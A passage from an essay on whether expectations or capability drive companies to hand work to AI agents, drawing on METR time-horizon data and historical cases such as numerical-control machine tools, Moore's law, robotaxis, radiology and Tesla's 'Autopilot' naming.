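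Their argument that agents will replace people, not just assist them, rests on a comparison between two ways of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean, but that person still has to be in the room. A robot that does the whole job needs no one there, so a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. Similarly, if a reviewer needs six minutes to check an insurance claim, ten reviewers can check at most 100 an hour, however good their software is. An insurer whose agent needs no reviewer can process as many claims as its computers can handle.

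The comparison leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose a human check costs $10 and catches every mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs $400 (these figures are invented). If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, checking them all prevents an average loss of $8 per claim, so the insurer saves money by not checking. If the agent gets 3% wrong, checking prevents an average loss of $12 per claim and is worth its cost.

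The insurer can also check only some of the claims. Suppose nine-tenths of the mistakes are in a tenth of the claims, and the insurer can tell which tenth. At an error rate of 2%, checking only those claims costs an average of $1 per claim and prevents an average loss of $7.20, which is better than checking everything or nothing. A company can thus get most of the advantage of a full substitute and still keep people who understand the work.

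But the determinist can fairly reply that agents will make fewer errors. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, even this selective check costs $1 and prevents a loss of only 36 cents. So the room-cleaning argument gets stronger as agents improve, provided that their remaining mistakes don't become more expensive as people trust them with larger decisions.

### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, holds a more careful version of the view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agrees with an old objection to determinism, that technology gives people new options without forcing them to take any, but says that military and economic competition forces people to take them.

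In his account, any group can at first ignore a new technology. If another group uses it to gain wealth or power, the first group comes under pressure to adopt it too, and may lose its resources if it refuses. People therefore have a lot of freedom in local decisions, but a whole way of life has to support itself economically and, through most of history, also had to survive attack. Over long periods, competition eliminates ways of life that fail to meet these demands.

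This explains why scholars keep disagreeing. Those who study how engineers and managers made particular decisions see people acting on ideas and interests and conclude that things could have gone otherwise, while those who study change over centuries find trends that no individual seems to control. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon. Researchers who have only seen wind and stones make waves might dismiss this correct observation because they can't see how the Moon would move the sea.

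Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted more than two centuries, Japan turned away from firearms and, by his account, lost the technology. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated their cannon. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Its earlier choice had been real, but it could last only as long as stronger powers left the country alone.

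Dafoe's theory should apply best where a rival can quickly take something from whoever holds back. He accepts that military competition has declined much in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences politics. Economic pressure varies too. An insurer can lose customers to a cheaper competitor. A government office that decides disability claims has no competitor, so it could keep its reviewers for decades if taxpayers were willing to pay them.

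Where competition is strong, it often works through anticipation. Dafoe calls this *vicarious selection* and illustrates it with the wind tunnel. Aircraft designers test wings in simulated flight conditions instead of building one plane after another and waiting for the bad ones to crash. Companies likewise try to work out what competition would do to them and change course before it happens. Dafoe admits that this creates a methodological problem, because one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness is driving their behaviour.

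Even on Dafoe's account, expectations can matter until real competition corrects them. If insurers wrongly believe that a rival without reviewers is about to undercut them, they may dismiss their own reviewers before anyone has undercut them. An observer would think competition had caused the dismissals, when the cause was a mistaken belief about competition.

### How fast is capability rising?

The determinist's case is stronger if AI is improving too quickly for beliefs to matter much. The best-known measurements of this progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks that it has about a 50% chance of completing.

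In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. The leading model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March the forecast already seemed much too conservative, because METR estimated the next version's time horizon at about 12 hours. This estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

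In November, METR published its latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and warned in the full title that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about eight times the January figure of five hours, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the newer one comes from a set with more long tasks.

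The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But if METR's human completion times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of a week could really be two days or more than two weeks.

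Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but the gains of 2026 were on tasks much longer than 30 minutes.

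All these figures are for a 50% success rate, which is far too low for settling insurance claims. Progress also shows more slowly on tasks where success is hard to check. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Settling a disputed claim is probably more like these tasks than like coding, where success is easier to check.

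Evidence also suggests that progress is speeding up. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

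Such rapid progress supports the determinist in one respect. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If beliefs decided whether firms delegate only within a tenfold range of time horizons, AI would pass through that range in about a year, which is less time than many companies take to reorganise a department.

But the same arithmetic makes timing much more important. A company that delegates a year early because of what it expects is relying on an agent with a tenth of the time horizon of the one it could have used by waiting. A year's difference in adoption might have mattered little when capability changed slowly, but at this pace it separates an agent that can handle half a day's work from one that can handle a week's.

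### What "delay, not prevent" concedes

Barnett and colleagues' thesis is about whether societies can do without a technology altogether. They accept that people have some influence, writing that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable" and that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

This is a large concession, because the counterfactual test can give different answers about whether an outcome happens and when. Even if agents will settle nearly all insurance claims by 2060 whatever anyone believes today, a forecast made in 2026 could still lead one insurer to lose its reviewers in 2028 instead of 2034. For those six years, people with disputed claims would have nobody competent to appeal to. Regulating how people use a technology includes deciding who supervises it, so Barnett and colleagues leave open who will keep oversight over the next ten years.

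*Water Above the Ocean* replies to them while largely sharing their view that technology shapes societies. It compares the future of AI to the end of British rule overseas. Britain was too small to govern a distant empire forever, so all its colonies were going to become independent. The United States did so quickly, Canada and Australia slowly and peacefully, and in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. People in those countries could have predicted very little about their own lives from knowing only that independence was inevitable.

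The path to autonomy can still matter after every firm has adopted it. Dafoe describes *technological momentum*, in which early investments make it expensive to change direction later. American cities that spread out around the car, for example, are now hard to make dense and walkable. An insurer that would have to rebuild its review team faces the same kind of cost. Dafoe cautions that people often overstate this effect, because the path that won was usually cheaper or better anyway. This caution applies less when the technology is changing fast, since firms may make lasting arrangements around an early and rather poor agent.

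The comparison with a stream also assumes that people will remain as bad at acting together as they have often been. But people, unlike water, can agree to stop, for example when firms adopt a common standard or governments sign treaties. A determinist can fairly reply that such institutions take decades to build and that AI may not leave decades, but that reply depends on a prediction about the speed of politics rather than a law about technology.

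The essay closes with a job advertisement, and Drago argues that people who really thought full automation inevitable would not need to recruit for it. But one can consistently believe that something is inevitable and try to bring it forward, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to *hasten* the outcome. Still, if engineers join because they believe automation is inevitable, and recruiting them makes it come sooner, then the belief affects when it happens. Drago also notes that very few people can advance the most capable AI, which would make their beliefs about the future unusually consequential.

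### Capability that expectations paid for

Capability is partly a product of beliefs, even though the argument so far has treated them as rival explanations. This overlap is the hardest problem for both sides.

Developers need money to build more capable models, and investors provide it when they expect those models to be profitable. Much of the expected profit depends on agents that can work without people. Developers use the money to hire researchers, buy computing power and train better models. These models seem to confirm what the investors expected and make it easier to raise more money.

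Each of these steps is visible in the industry. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time, in an offering that Newsroom America, following MIT Technology Review, describes as a blockbuster. Anyone who buys the shares is paying now for profits that may come years later. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and reportedly had to raise that to $1.5 billion before he accepted. Nobody would make such an offer without very high expectations. The offer also shows that more capital does not always produce more capability, because money is of limited use when there are few people worth hiring.

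Drago goes further and argues that people's choices produced the whole AI boom. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom, although most people in the company did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that these decisions brought general AI decades closer.

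If he is right, these cases are evidence against determinism, but not all of them are evidence for a self-fulfilling expectation. The donors probably acted on a belief about what AI could become. ChatGPT is closer to the opposite, since its makers expected little and the public's response surprised them.

Dafoe's account also suggests that "decades" is too long. The main ideas behind neural networks existed for a long time but had little effect until computing power became cheap enough. Any doctoral student could then experiment with them, so somebody would probably have made the breakthroughs within a limited period. This argument is persuasive for ideas such as the transformer but less so for the largest models, because a student can try out a new design cheaply but can't pay for a data centre. How soon anyone trains a model of a given size depends on who is willing to finance it.

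The determinist can reply that investors are responding to real returns. Customers pay for AI because it does useful work, and the revenue would finance better models even if nobody had grand expectations. On this view, the investors' belief is an accurate forecast. METR's findings at Anthropic offer some support. The METR researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration, and they attribute most of it to AI. AI models would then be helping to produce better ones, and progress would depend less on investors' enthusiasm.

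This reply is right about part of the process. But METR's finding concerns why progress has accelerated, and is little evidence of how much the earlier pace depended on money. The models that now help with research also run on hardware that someone had to pay for. And an accurate forecast can still help cause what it predicts. For example, a bank that correctly expects a bridge to earn enough in tolls will lend the money to build it, and the bridge wouldn't be built without that loan.

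How much this matters depends on how much the technology would have improved on revenue alone. In the illustrative example, suppose that *q* is now 7 and that it rises by 0.5 a year on revenue from customers, plus another 1 a year if investors expect autonomous agents. *q* then reaches 10 in two years if they do and in six if they don't. The investors' belief brings full delegation forward by four years, but the industry would have reached it anyway.

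Suppose instead that each new model costs more than the last, and that revenue alone could fund new models only until *q* reached 9. Whether *q* ever passed 10 would then depend on investors' expectations. Drago's example of renewable energy fits this second case. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power while it was too expensive to compete, and costs then fell as production grew. If support had stopped early, the technology might have stayed expensive and its critics would have seemed right.

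AI is probably closer to the first case, because agents already do work that people would pay for without any promise of full autonomy. That makes a permanent halt unlikely and a substantial delay quite plausible. METR measured how capability grew while investors expected a great deal from AI, so its measurements cannot show how long the delay would have been.

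## Have expectations steered automation in the past?

Older technologies are easier to judge than AI, because enough time has passed to compare what people expected with what they got.

### Machine tools

In the 1940s machinists cut metal parts by steering a machine tool by hand, a skill that took years to learn. Engineers found two main ways to automate this. With *record-playback*, the machine recorded the motions on tape while a machinist made the first part, then replayed the tape to make copies. With *numerical control*, a programmer worked from the blueprint and described the tool's motions mathematically. The reference publisher EBSCO explains that record-playback multiplied the value of a machinist's skill while numerical control reduced the need for it, which may partly explain why managers were never fully satisfied with record-playback.

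Numerical control prevailed, although the historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* that competing methods were just as promising. He argues that the people in charge rejected them because those methods left control of production with skilled workers instead of managers and programmers. This choice rested on the expectation that the factory of the future would hardly need skilled workers. *Fortune* magazine had published an article called "Machines Without Men" in 1946. The United States Air Force, the most important backer of numerical control, financed its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1949 and later bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors' factories.

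If Noble is right, the belief had a limited effect. Without it, companies would still have automated machine tools, but machinists would have kept the job of working out how to make each part.

The best rival explanation is that the Air Force needed parts that suited numerical control. Fast aircraft required large panels with continuously changing curves, which manufacturers milled from solid metal. Record-playback can only copy motions a machinist can make, and hardly anyone can steer a cutter accurately in several directions at once. Numerical control avoids this limit by working from a mathematical description. Record-playback also had early technical problems. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, which had reviewed Noble's book, a specialist in numerical control also objected that Noble's argument did not work for the tool and die industry, which supplies the makers of machine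 tools.

The point about aircraft is convincing, but it doesn't explain why numerical control should also have been the better choice for a small workshop that made brackets. The Air Force's funding matters here because its contractors never had to ask whether the machines were worth their full price. Nobody spent comparable sums on record-playback, so we can't know how good it would have become. However, numerical control spread widely only from the 1970s, when machines with their own computers came into use, which suggests that most firms cared more about cost and performance than about the Air Force's vision.

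This may also not be a case of expectation at all. A manager who wants more control over the shop floor has a motive to choose numerical control without believing anything about the future. Noble's history includes a large General Electric plant in Massachusetts, where the new equipment became part of disputes over job classifications and managers' authority. These disputes are evidence of conflicting interests, and they would probably have occurred even if nobody had predicted a factory without workers.

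### Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. The integrated circuit was only five years old at the time (Flamm, 2004, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*). Moore later co-founded Intel, and in 1975 he revised his predicted doubling time to two years.

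According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore used the law to push his engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. But Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment. So Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international technology roadmaps, which listed what each new generation of chips would require and when.

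A roadmap is useful because suppliers depend on one another. Suppose a company is considering developing a machine that can print finer circuit patterns. The machine will take years to develop, and it will be worthless if no chemical firm has a coating that can hold those patterns, or if chipmakers aren't ready to buy. The chemical firm faces the same risk with its coating. Each should invest only if it expects the others to be ready at about the same time, and the roadmap gave them all the same date. In terms of Krugman's model, their choices were strongly linked, so a shared expectation could make a large difference.

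Moore himself came to see his law this way. In van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he recalls growing more relaxed about the name once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". By King and Mertens's standard, though, the roadmap was closer to a plan than a prophecy, because everyone who signed up to it knew the dates would hold only if they all worked to meet them.

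The rival explanation is that chipmakers shrank transistors because it was profitable. For decades, smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and used less power, so any chipmaker would have wanted them. Chipmakers also faced fierce competition. The industry's roadmap body recalls in its own history, IRDS (2023), that Japanese firms began to export memory chips at competitive prices, that the American consortium Sematech helped restore the country's equipment suppliers, and that Intel went from releasing a new processor every four years in the 1980s to releasing one every year.

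Mollick (2006) adds that the reputation of Moore's law as the premier example of a self-fulfilling prophecy seems odd given its actual performance. Moore himself revised the doubling period from one year to two. Over ten years, the original rate multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while the revised rate multiplies it by 32. A law that covers both rates will seem to have come true under a wide range of outcomes. The roadmaps were much more specific, so they are better evidence of influence than the law itself. They probably made progress faster and more regular, in a direction the industry would have taken anyway.

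The industry then met physical limits that its timetable could not change. The insulating layer inside each transistor became so thin that current leaked through it, a problem the IRDS history introduces with the words "The end is near". Chipmakers solved it with new materials, but from about 2005 heat kept them from raising processor speeds as they had before. By then, a new factory cost more than $1 billion. HPCwire reported that the last edition of the international roadmap forecast that the traditional shrinking of transistors would stop being economical in 2021, although the roadmap also stated that Moore's law would continue for some time.

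Intel had already fallen behind by then. It had planned to mass-produce its "10-nanometre" chips by about 2016 but didn't do so until 2019, even though few companies have had more reason to believe in a forecast or more money to spend on meeting it.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. That year Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet, which could provide a million trips a day. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise planned to open a robotaxi service in San Francisco by the end of 2019, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

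Investors and carmakers acted on these expectations. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment in self-driving technology between August 2014 and June 2017. All the dates passed without the promised result. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion.

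The simplest explanation is that driving was harder than the forecasters thought. A car can handle nearly all traffic correctly and still be far too dangerous to drive alone, because the remaining situations are rare, varied and sometimes fatal. A taxi company can't tolerate a mediocre driver the way an insurer can tolerate a mediocre claims agent for years. In terms of the illustrative example, *q* was too low for any amount of shared belief to help.

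Driverless taxis did arrive later. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October the company opened it to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles in five places where it already operated, an area about as large as Tesla's whole service area in Houston (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

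The most detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year before. That is about 51,000 a day, a twentieth of the number Waymo suggested in 2018 that its Jaguars could provide, although California is only part of its market. Nearly half the miles its cars drove in the state from July to September were without a passenger. Waymo reported 201 collisions of any kind in that quarter, down from 291 in the previous one, even though its cars drove 18% further.

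Waymo's remote staff still help these cars. They did so 161,824 times in California that quarter, about four times per hundred rides, or once every 206 miles. The company also stopped using freeways for more than two months and returned to them gradually from the end of July. It could do this because changes to where the cars may go are fairly easy to reverse. The 2026 service is open only in certain areas and keeps people on call, whereas forecasters in 2016 mostly imagined a car that would replace human drivers everywhere.

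The expectation of self-driving cars probably brought driverless taxis forward by some years, even though it was badly wrong about the date. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Alphabet paid for it through many years in which it earned very little. No owner would do that without believing that the cars would eventually work, so Waymo in its present form would almost certainly not exist without that belief. But another company might have started later and caught up quickly, because much of the progress in chips and machine learning came from outside the car industry.

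### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Gans, an economist who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. Gans now distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice about training, which also depended on how hospitals work.

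This advice could have been self-fulfilling in the same way as the insurer's decision to stop training reviewers. American programmes admit at least 1,100 diagnostic radiology trainees a year. If they had closed for five years, the country would eventually have had about 5,500 fewer radiologists, equal to a seventh of the 38,306 practising in 2022. Hospitals with too few people to read their scans would have had a strong reason to press regulators to let software read scans alone.

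The programmes expanded instead. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a Yale team's finding that training posts rose by 33%, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. The number of practising radiologists grew by 12% between 2010 and 2022, only just keeping up with the population. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and in May 2026 employers had 1,470 vacancies that had been open for more than 60 days.

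Some students did listen to predictions like Hinton's. *AI deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology, survey finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports on a survey at 32 American medical schools, which found that a sixth of the students who would have put radiology first chose something else because of AI. In Canada, the share of medical graduates who made radiology their first choice fell from 4.5% in 2010 to 3.1% in 2020, though this period began well before Hinton spoke, and students also had workload and pay to consider.

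Their choices had little effect on the number of trainees because there were far more applicants than posts. Programmes filled all but one of their 1,129 diagnostic posts in 2022 and all but 25 of 1,239 in 2026 (AuntMinnie, 2026). But the surplus of applicants has been shrinking, and APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, reports that the number of applicants is down 15.5% from 2023. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear of AI, even if unfounded, could make the shortage worse.

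Hinton's prediction failed even though capable software existed. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The FDA has since cleared more than 700 radiology models. Mousa gives three main reasons why these models have not replaced radiologists.

- Models often do worse in practice than in tests. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers did not use.
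- Regulators demand much more evidence for software that works without a doctor, and insurers hesitate to cover it. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.
- Reading images is only part of the job. It took up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach.

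Demand also affects whether automation reduces jobs. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Doctors responded by ordering more imaging, and its use among insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa finds that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change. Caseloads rose by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

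Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. But others now expect AI to replace radiologists. The head of New York City's public hospital system told a conference in 2026 that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed, as Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports. AI is much better than it was in 2016, so this forecast may be accurate. Hospitals also have more reason to act on it during a shortage of radiologists.

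### Does the ideal of a human-like machine steer research?

Noble's argument concerned one choice between two machines, but some economists make a similar argument about AI research as a whole. Erik Brynjolfsson's essay *The Turing Trap* (2022) takes its name from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks this ideal has led researchers to concentrate on imitating people instead of building machines that do what people can't. A machine that imitates workers can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power. Wealth and political influence then pass to those who control the machines, and everyone else is trapped because they have lost the means to change course.

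Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitation wastes most of the technology's potential. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job of their day, they would have had plenty of pottery and clothing without working for it, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give beliefs an even larger role in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that technology follows the vision of whoever has the power to persuade others, and that today's leading vision is to make machines match human intelligence rather than make them useful to people. They say one result is "so-so automation", such as self-checkout tills, which replaces workers but adds little to productivity.

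The standard reply is that companies automate when it is cheaper, whatever researchers imagine. American farming provides good evidence for this, because a change in the supply of labour led farmers to automate without any new vision of the future. In 1964 the United States ended the *bracero* programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found that ending it did not raise American farm workers' wages, because farmers switched to machines or to other crops. Within about five years, machines were harvesting nearly all of California's tomatoes for canning.

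Taxes also encourage automation. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. At these rates, if a task costs $100 before tax whether a worker or a program does it, the worker costs more than $125 after tax and the program about $105, so a firm would choose the program even if it were somewhat less efficient. Brynjolfsson also lists tax policy among the causes of excessive automation, alongside the aims of researchers and managers.

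Prices explain adoption better than they explain research. Farmers could mechanise so quickly after 1964 because researchers at the University of California had already spent years developing a harvester and a tomato that was firm enough to survive it. The researchers had to guess what farmers would need long before the labour disappeared. People who fund AI research today are in a similar position, since a product that doesn't exist yet has no price. Their beliefs about what AI is for can influence decisions more at that stage than a company's beliefs can when it compares finished products.

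In radiology, the ideal of a human-like machine may have influenced what researchers measured, while institutions decided how people used the result. CheXNet's developers compared it with radiologists, which is a natural test if the aim is to match people, rather than testing how much it improved radiologists' work. Yet most of the products that hospitals can buy assist doctors, because regulation and payment rules make those easier to sell.

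### Coordination and visible failure

In these cases, an expectation seems to have had more influence when somebody used it to coordinate suppliers, and to have done less damage when people could quickly see that it was wrong.

The semiconductor roadmaps coordinated hundreds of companies, and the Air Force did something similar for numerical control by guaranteeing toolmakers a market. The driverless-car companies mostly kept their work secret from one another and had no common timetable. In radiology, many organisations would have had to act on Hinton's prediction together. A hospital could not let software read scans alone unless regulators approved it, Medicare paid for it and insurers covered its mistakes. Each of these bodies had good reason to wait for evidence that only wider use could provide.

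Failure became apparent quickly in chipmaking, where companies learn from test chips whether a new process works, and in self-driving cars, where crashes and missed launch dates make the news. It was much harder to see in machine tools, because Air Force funding hid the cost of numerical control and there was no well-developed alternative to compare it with.

Computer aids for reading mammograms provide another, older test of this pattern. Companies developed them in the 1990s to mark suspicious areas on the images, and early trials suggested that doctors found more cancers with them. The American regulator approved the aids in 1998. Medicare began to pay for them in 2001, and radiologists received $7 more for each mammogram they read with one. By 2010, radiologists were using the software on about 74% of American mammograms.

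Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted software to help read mammograms, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare kept paying extra for use of the software until 2018.

The payments would have encouraged use whatever radiologists believed, but Medicare presumably offered them because it expected the aids to save lives. That expectation went uncorrected for so long because the problem showed up only when clinics were compared with each other. When a biopsy finds nothing, the doctor and the patient are relieved, and neither has much reason to blame the software. Mistakes would be similarly hard to notice in many of the decisions that companies now consider handing to AI agents. For example, a customer whose claim an agent wrongly rejects may give up without appealing.

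## Do companies' descriptions of AI change how much people hand over?

Managers who can't easily see an agent's mistakes have to rely more on what other people say about it, and much of what managers hear comes from the companies that sell agents. These companies describe AI in their leaders' essays about the future and in the names and advertisements of their current products.

### Two essays about the future

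In autumn 2024, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, each published an essay about AI on a personal website. Both men expect AI to act on its own. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman predicts autonomous personal assistants that will carry out tasks such as coordinating someone's medical care. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI that can spend hours, days or weeks on a task as a capable employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.

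Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares the essays closely and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

- **Self-exemption.** The writer rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- **Teleological naturalisation.** The writer presents AI as the next stage of history instead of the result of particular decisions. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of disputed research and heavy investment to the words "deep learning worked".
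- **Qualified acknowledgement.** The writer concedes a risk and quickly moves past it. Altman accepts that AI will change jobs, but adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer describes a future that depends on companies like his own, without discussing them as businesses. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors.

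The second move is the most relevant to delegation, because a manager who accepts that nobody chose the rise of autonomous AI and nobody can stop it has little left to decide except when to adapt.

Barkett argues that two rival companies with different cultures would both write this way only if their position in the industry pushed them towards it. That is plausible, but two essays are a small sample, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness. Barkett thinks Amodei's opening cautions do nothing to narrow the predictions that follow. This is debatable, because Amodei also discusses five things that would hold back even a very intelligent system, such as the slowness of physical experiments and a lack of data, and these make the predictions more modest.

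Barkett analyzes how the essays work as texts and leaves readers' responses to future research. The essays are therefore good evidence of what these leaders wanted people to expect, but they don't show that anyone delegated more as a result.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, makes a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that constant talk of AGI gives the present course of AI a "veneer of inevitability" and governments an excuse to do nothing. The institute gives many examples of companies talking this way, but much less evidence that such talk is why governments hold back. Governments may also want economic growth or fear falling behind China. The institute also argued that AI models were much shallower than the companies suggested, a claim that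 is harder to defend now that the best agents can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

### From copilots to coworkers

Product names have changed along with the products. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub called their AI assistants "Copilot", which implies that a human is flying the plane, while the newer term "agent" does not imply this. When OpenAI introduced agent mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, it promised that the system would handle complex tasks "from start to finish". It also told users that they were "always in control", since ChatGPT would ask permission before doing anything consequential and they could interrupt it at any time. Both statements can be true, but a user who hands over a whole task may not be watching when they need to interrupt.

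In January 2026, Anthropic released a product called Cowork, and a month later OpenAI launched a platform on which companies can build and manage "AI coworkers". Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give other examples in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. The bank BNY Mellon reports that "digital employees" work on its payments team, and Amazon describes the next phase of its call-centre software as "intelligent teammates". Wiles and colleagues also surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said that their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that AI agents already appear on their organisation's staff or workflow charts.

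Companies defend words like "autonomous" and "agent" as descriptions of what their products do. ServiceNow, which makes software for running large organisations, sells an "Autonomous Workforce". According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*, ServiceNow claims that this product resolves over 90% of basic internal IT problems unaided. If so, "autonomous" is a fair description for that kind of work, and "copilot" would be misleading. "Agent" is also fair, since an agent is a different kind of product from software that only suggests the next line of an email.

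"Employee" is harder to defend as a description. An employer can train, reward, discipline or dismiss an employee, who can also be held responsible for mistakes. Wiles and colleagues illustrate the difference with Heath Ledger, an imaginary AI employee in a company's accounts department, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and schedules routine payments, but a human manager has to approve the payments before any money leaves the company. That manager is an approver in the Knight Institute's terms, and would still be one if the company called Heath Ledger a tool. Calling an agent an employee therefore doesn't establish how much it may do, but it could still affect how people treat it.

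### What drivers expect from "Autopilot"

Carmakers faced this problem before AI companies did. Around 2018, several of them sold systems that could steer and keep their distance from the car in front but needed the driver's constant attention. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied the effect of the systems' names in *What's in a name?* (2020). The institute asked 2,005 drivers what they thought would be safe to do while using such a system. Interviewers told them only the system's name, not its maker or what it did. The names were Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura).

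Of the drivers who heard the name Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. About 6% thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with about 3% for the other systems.

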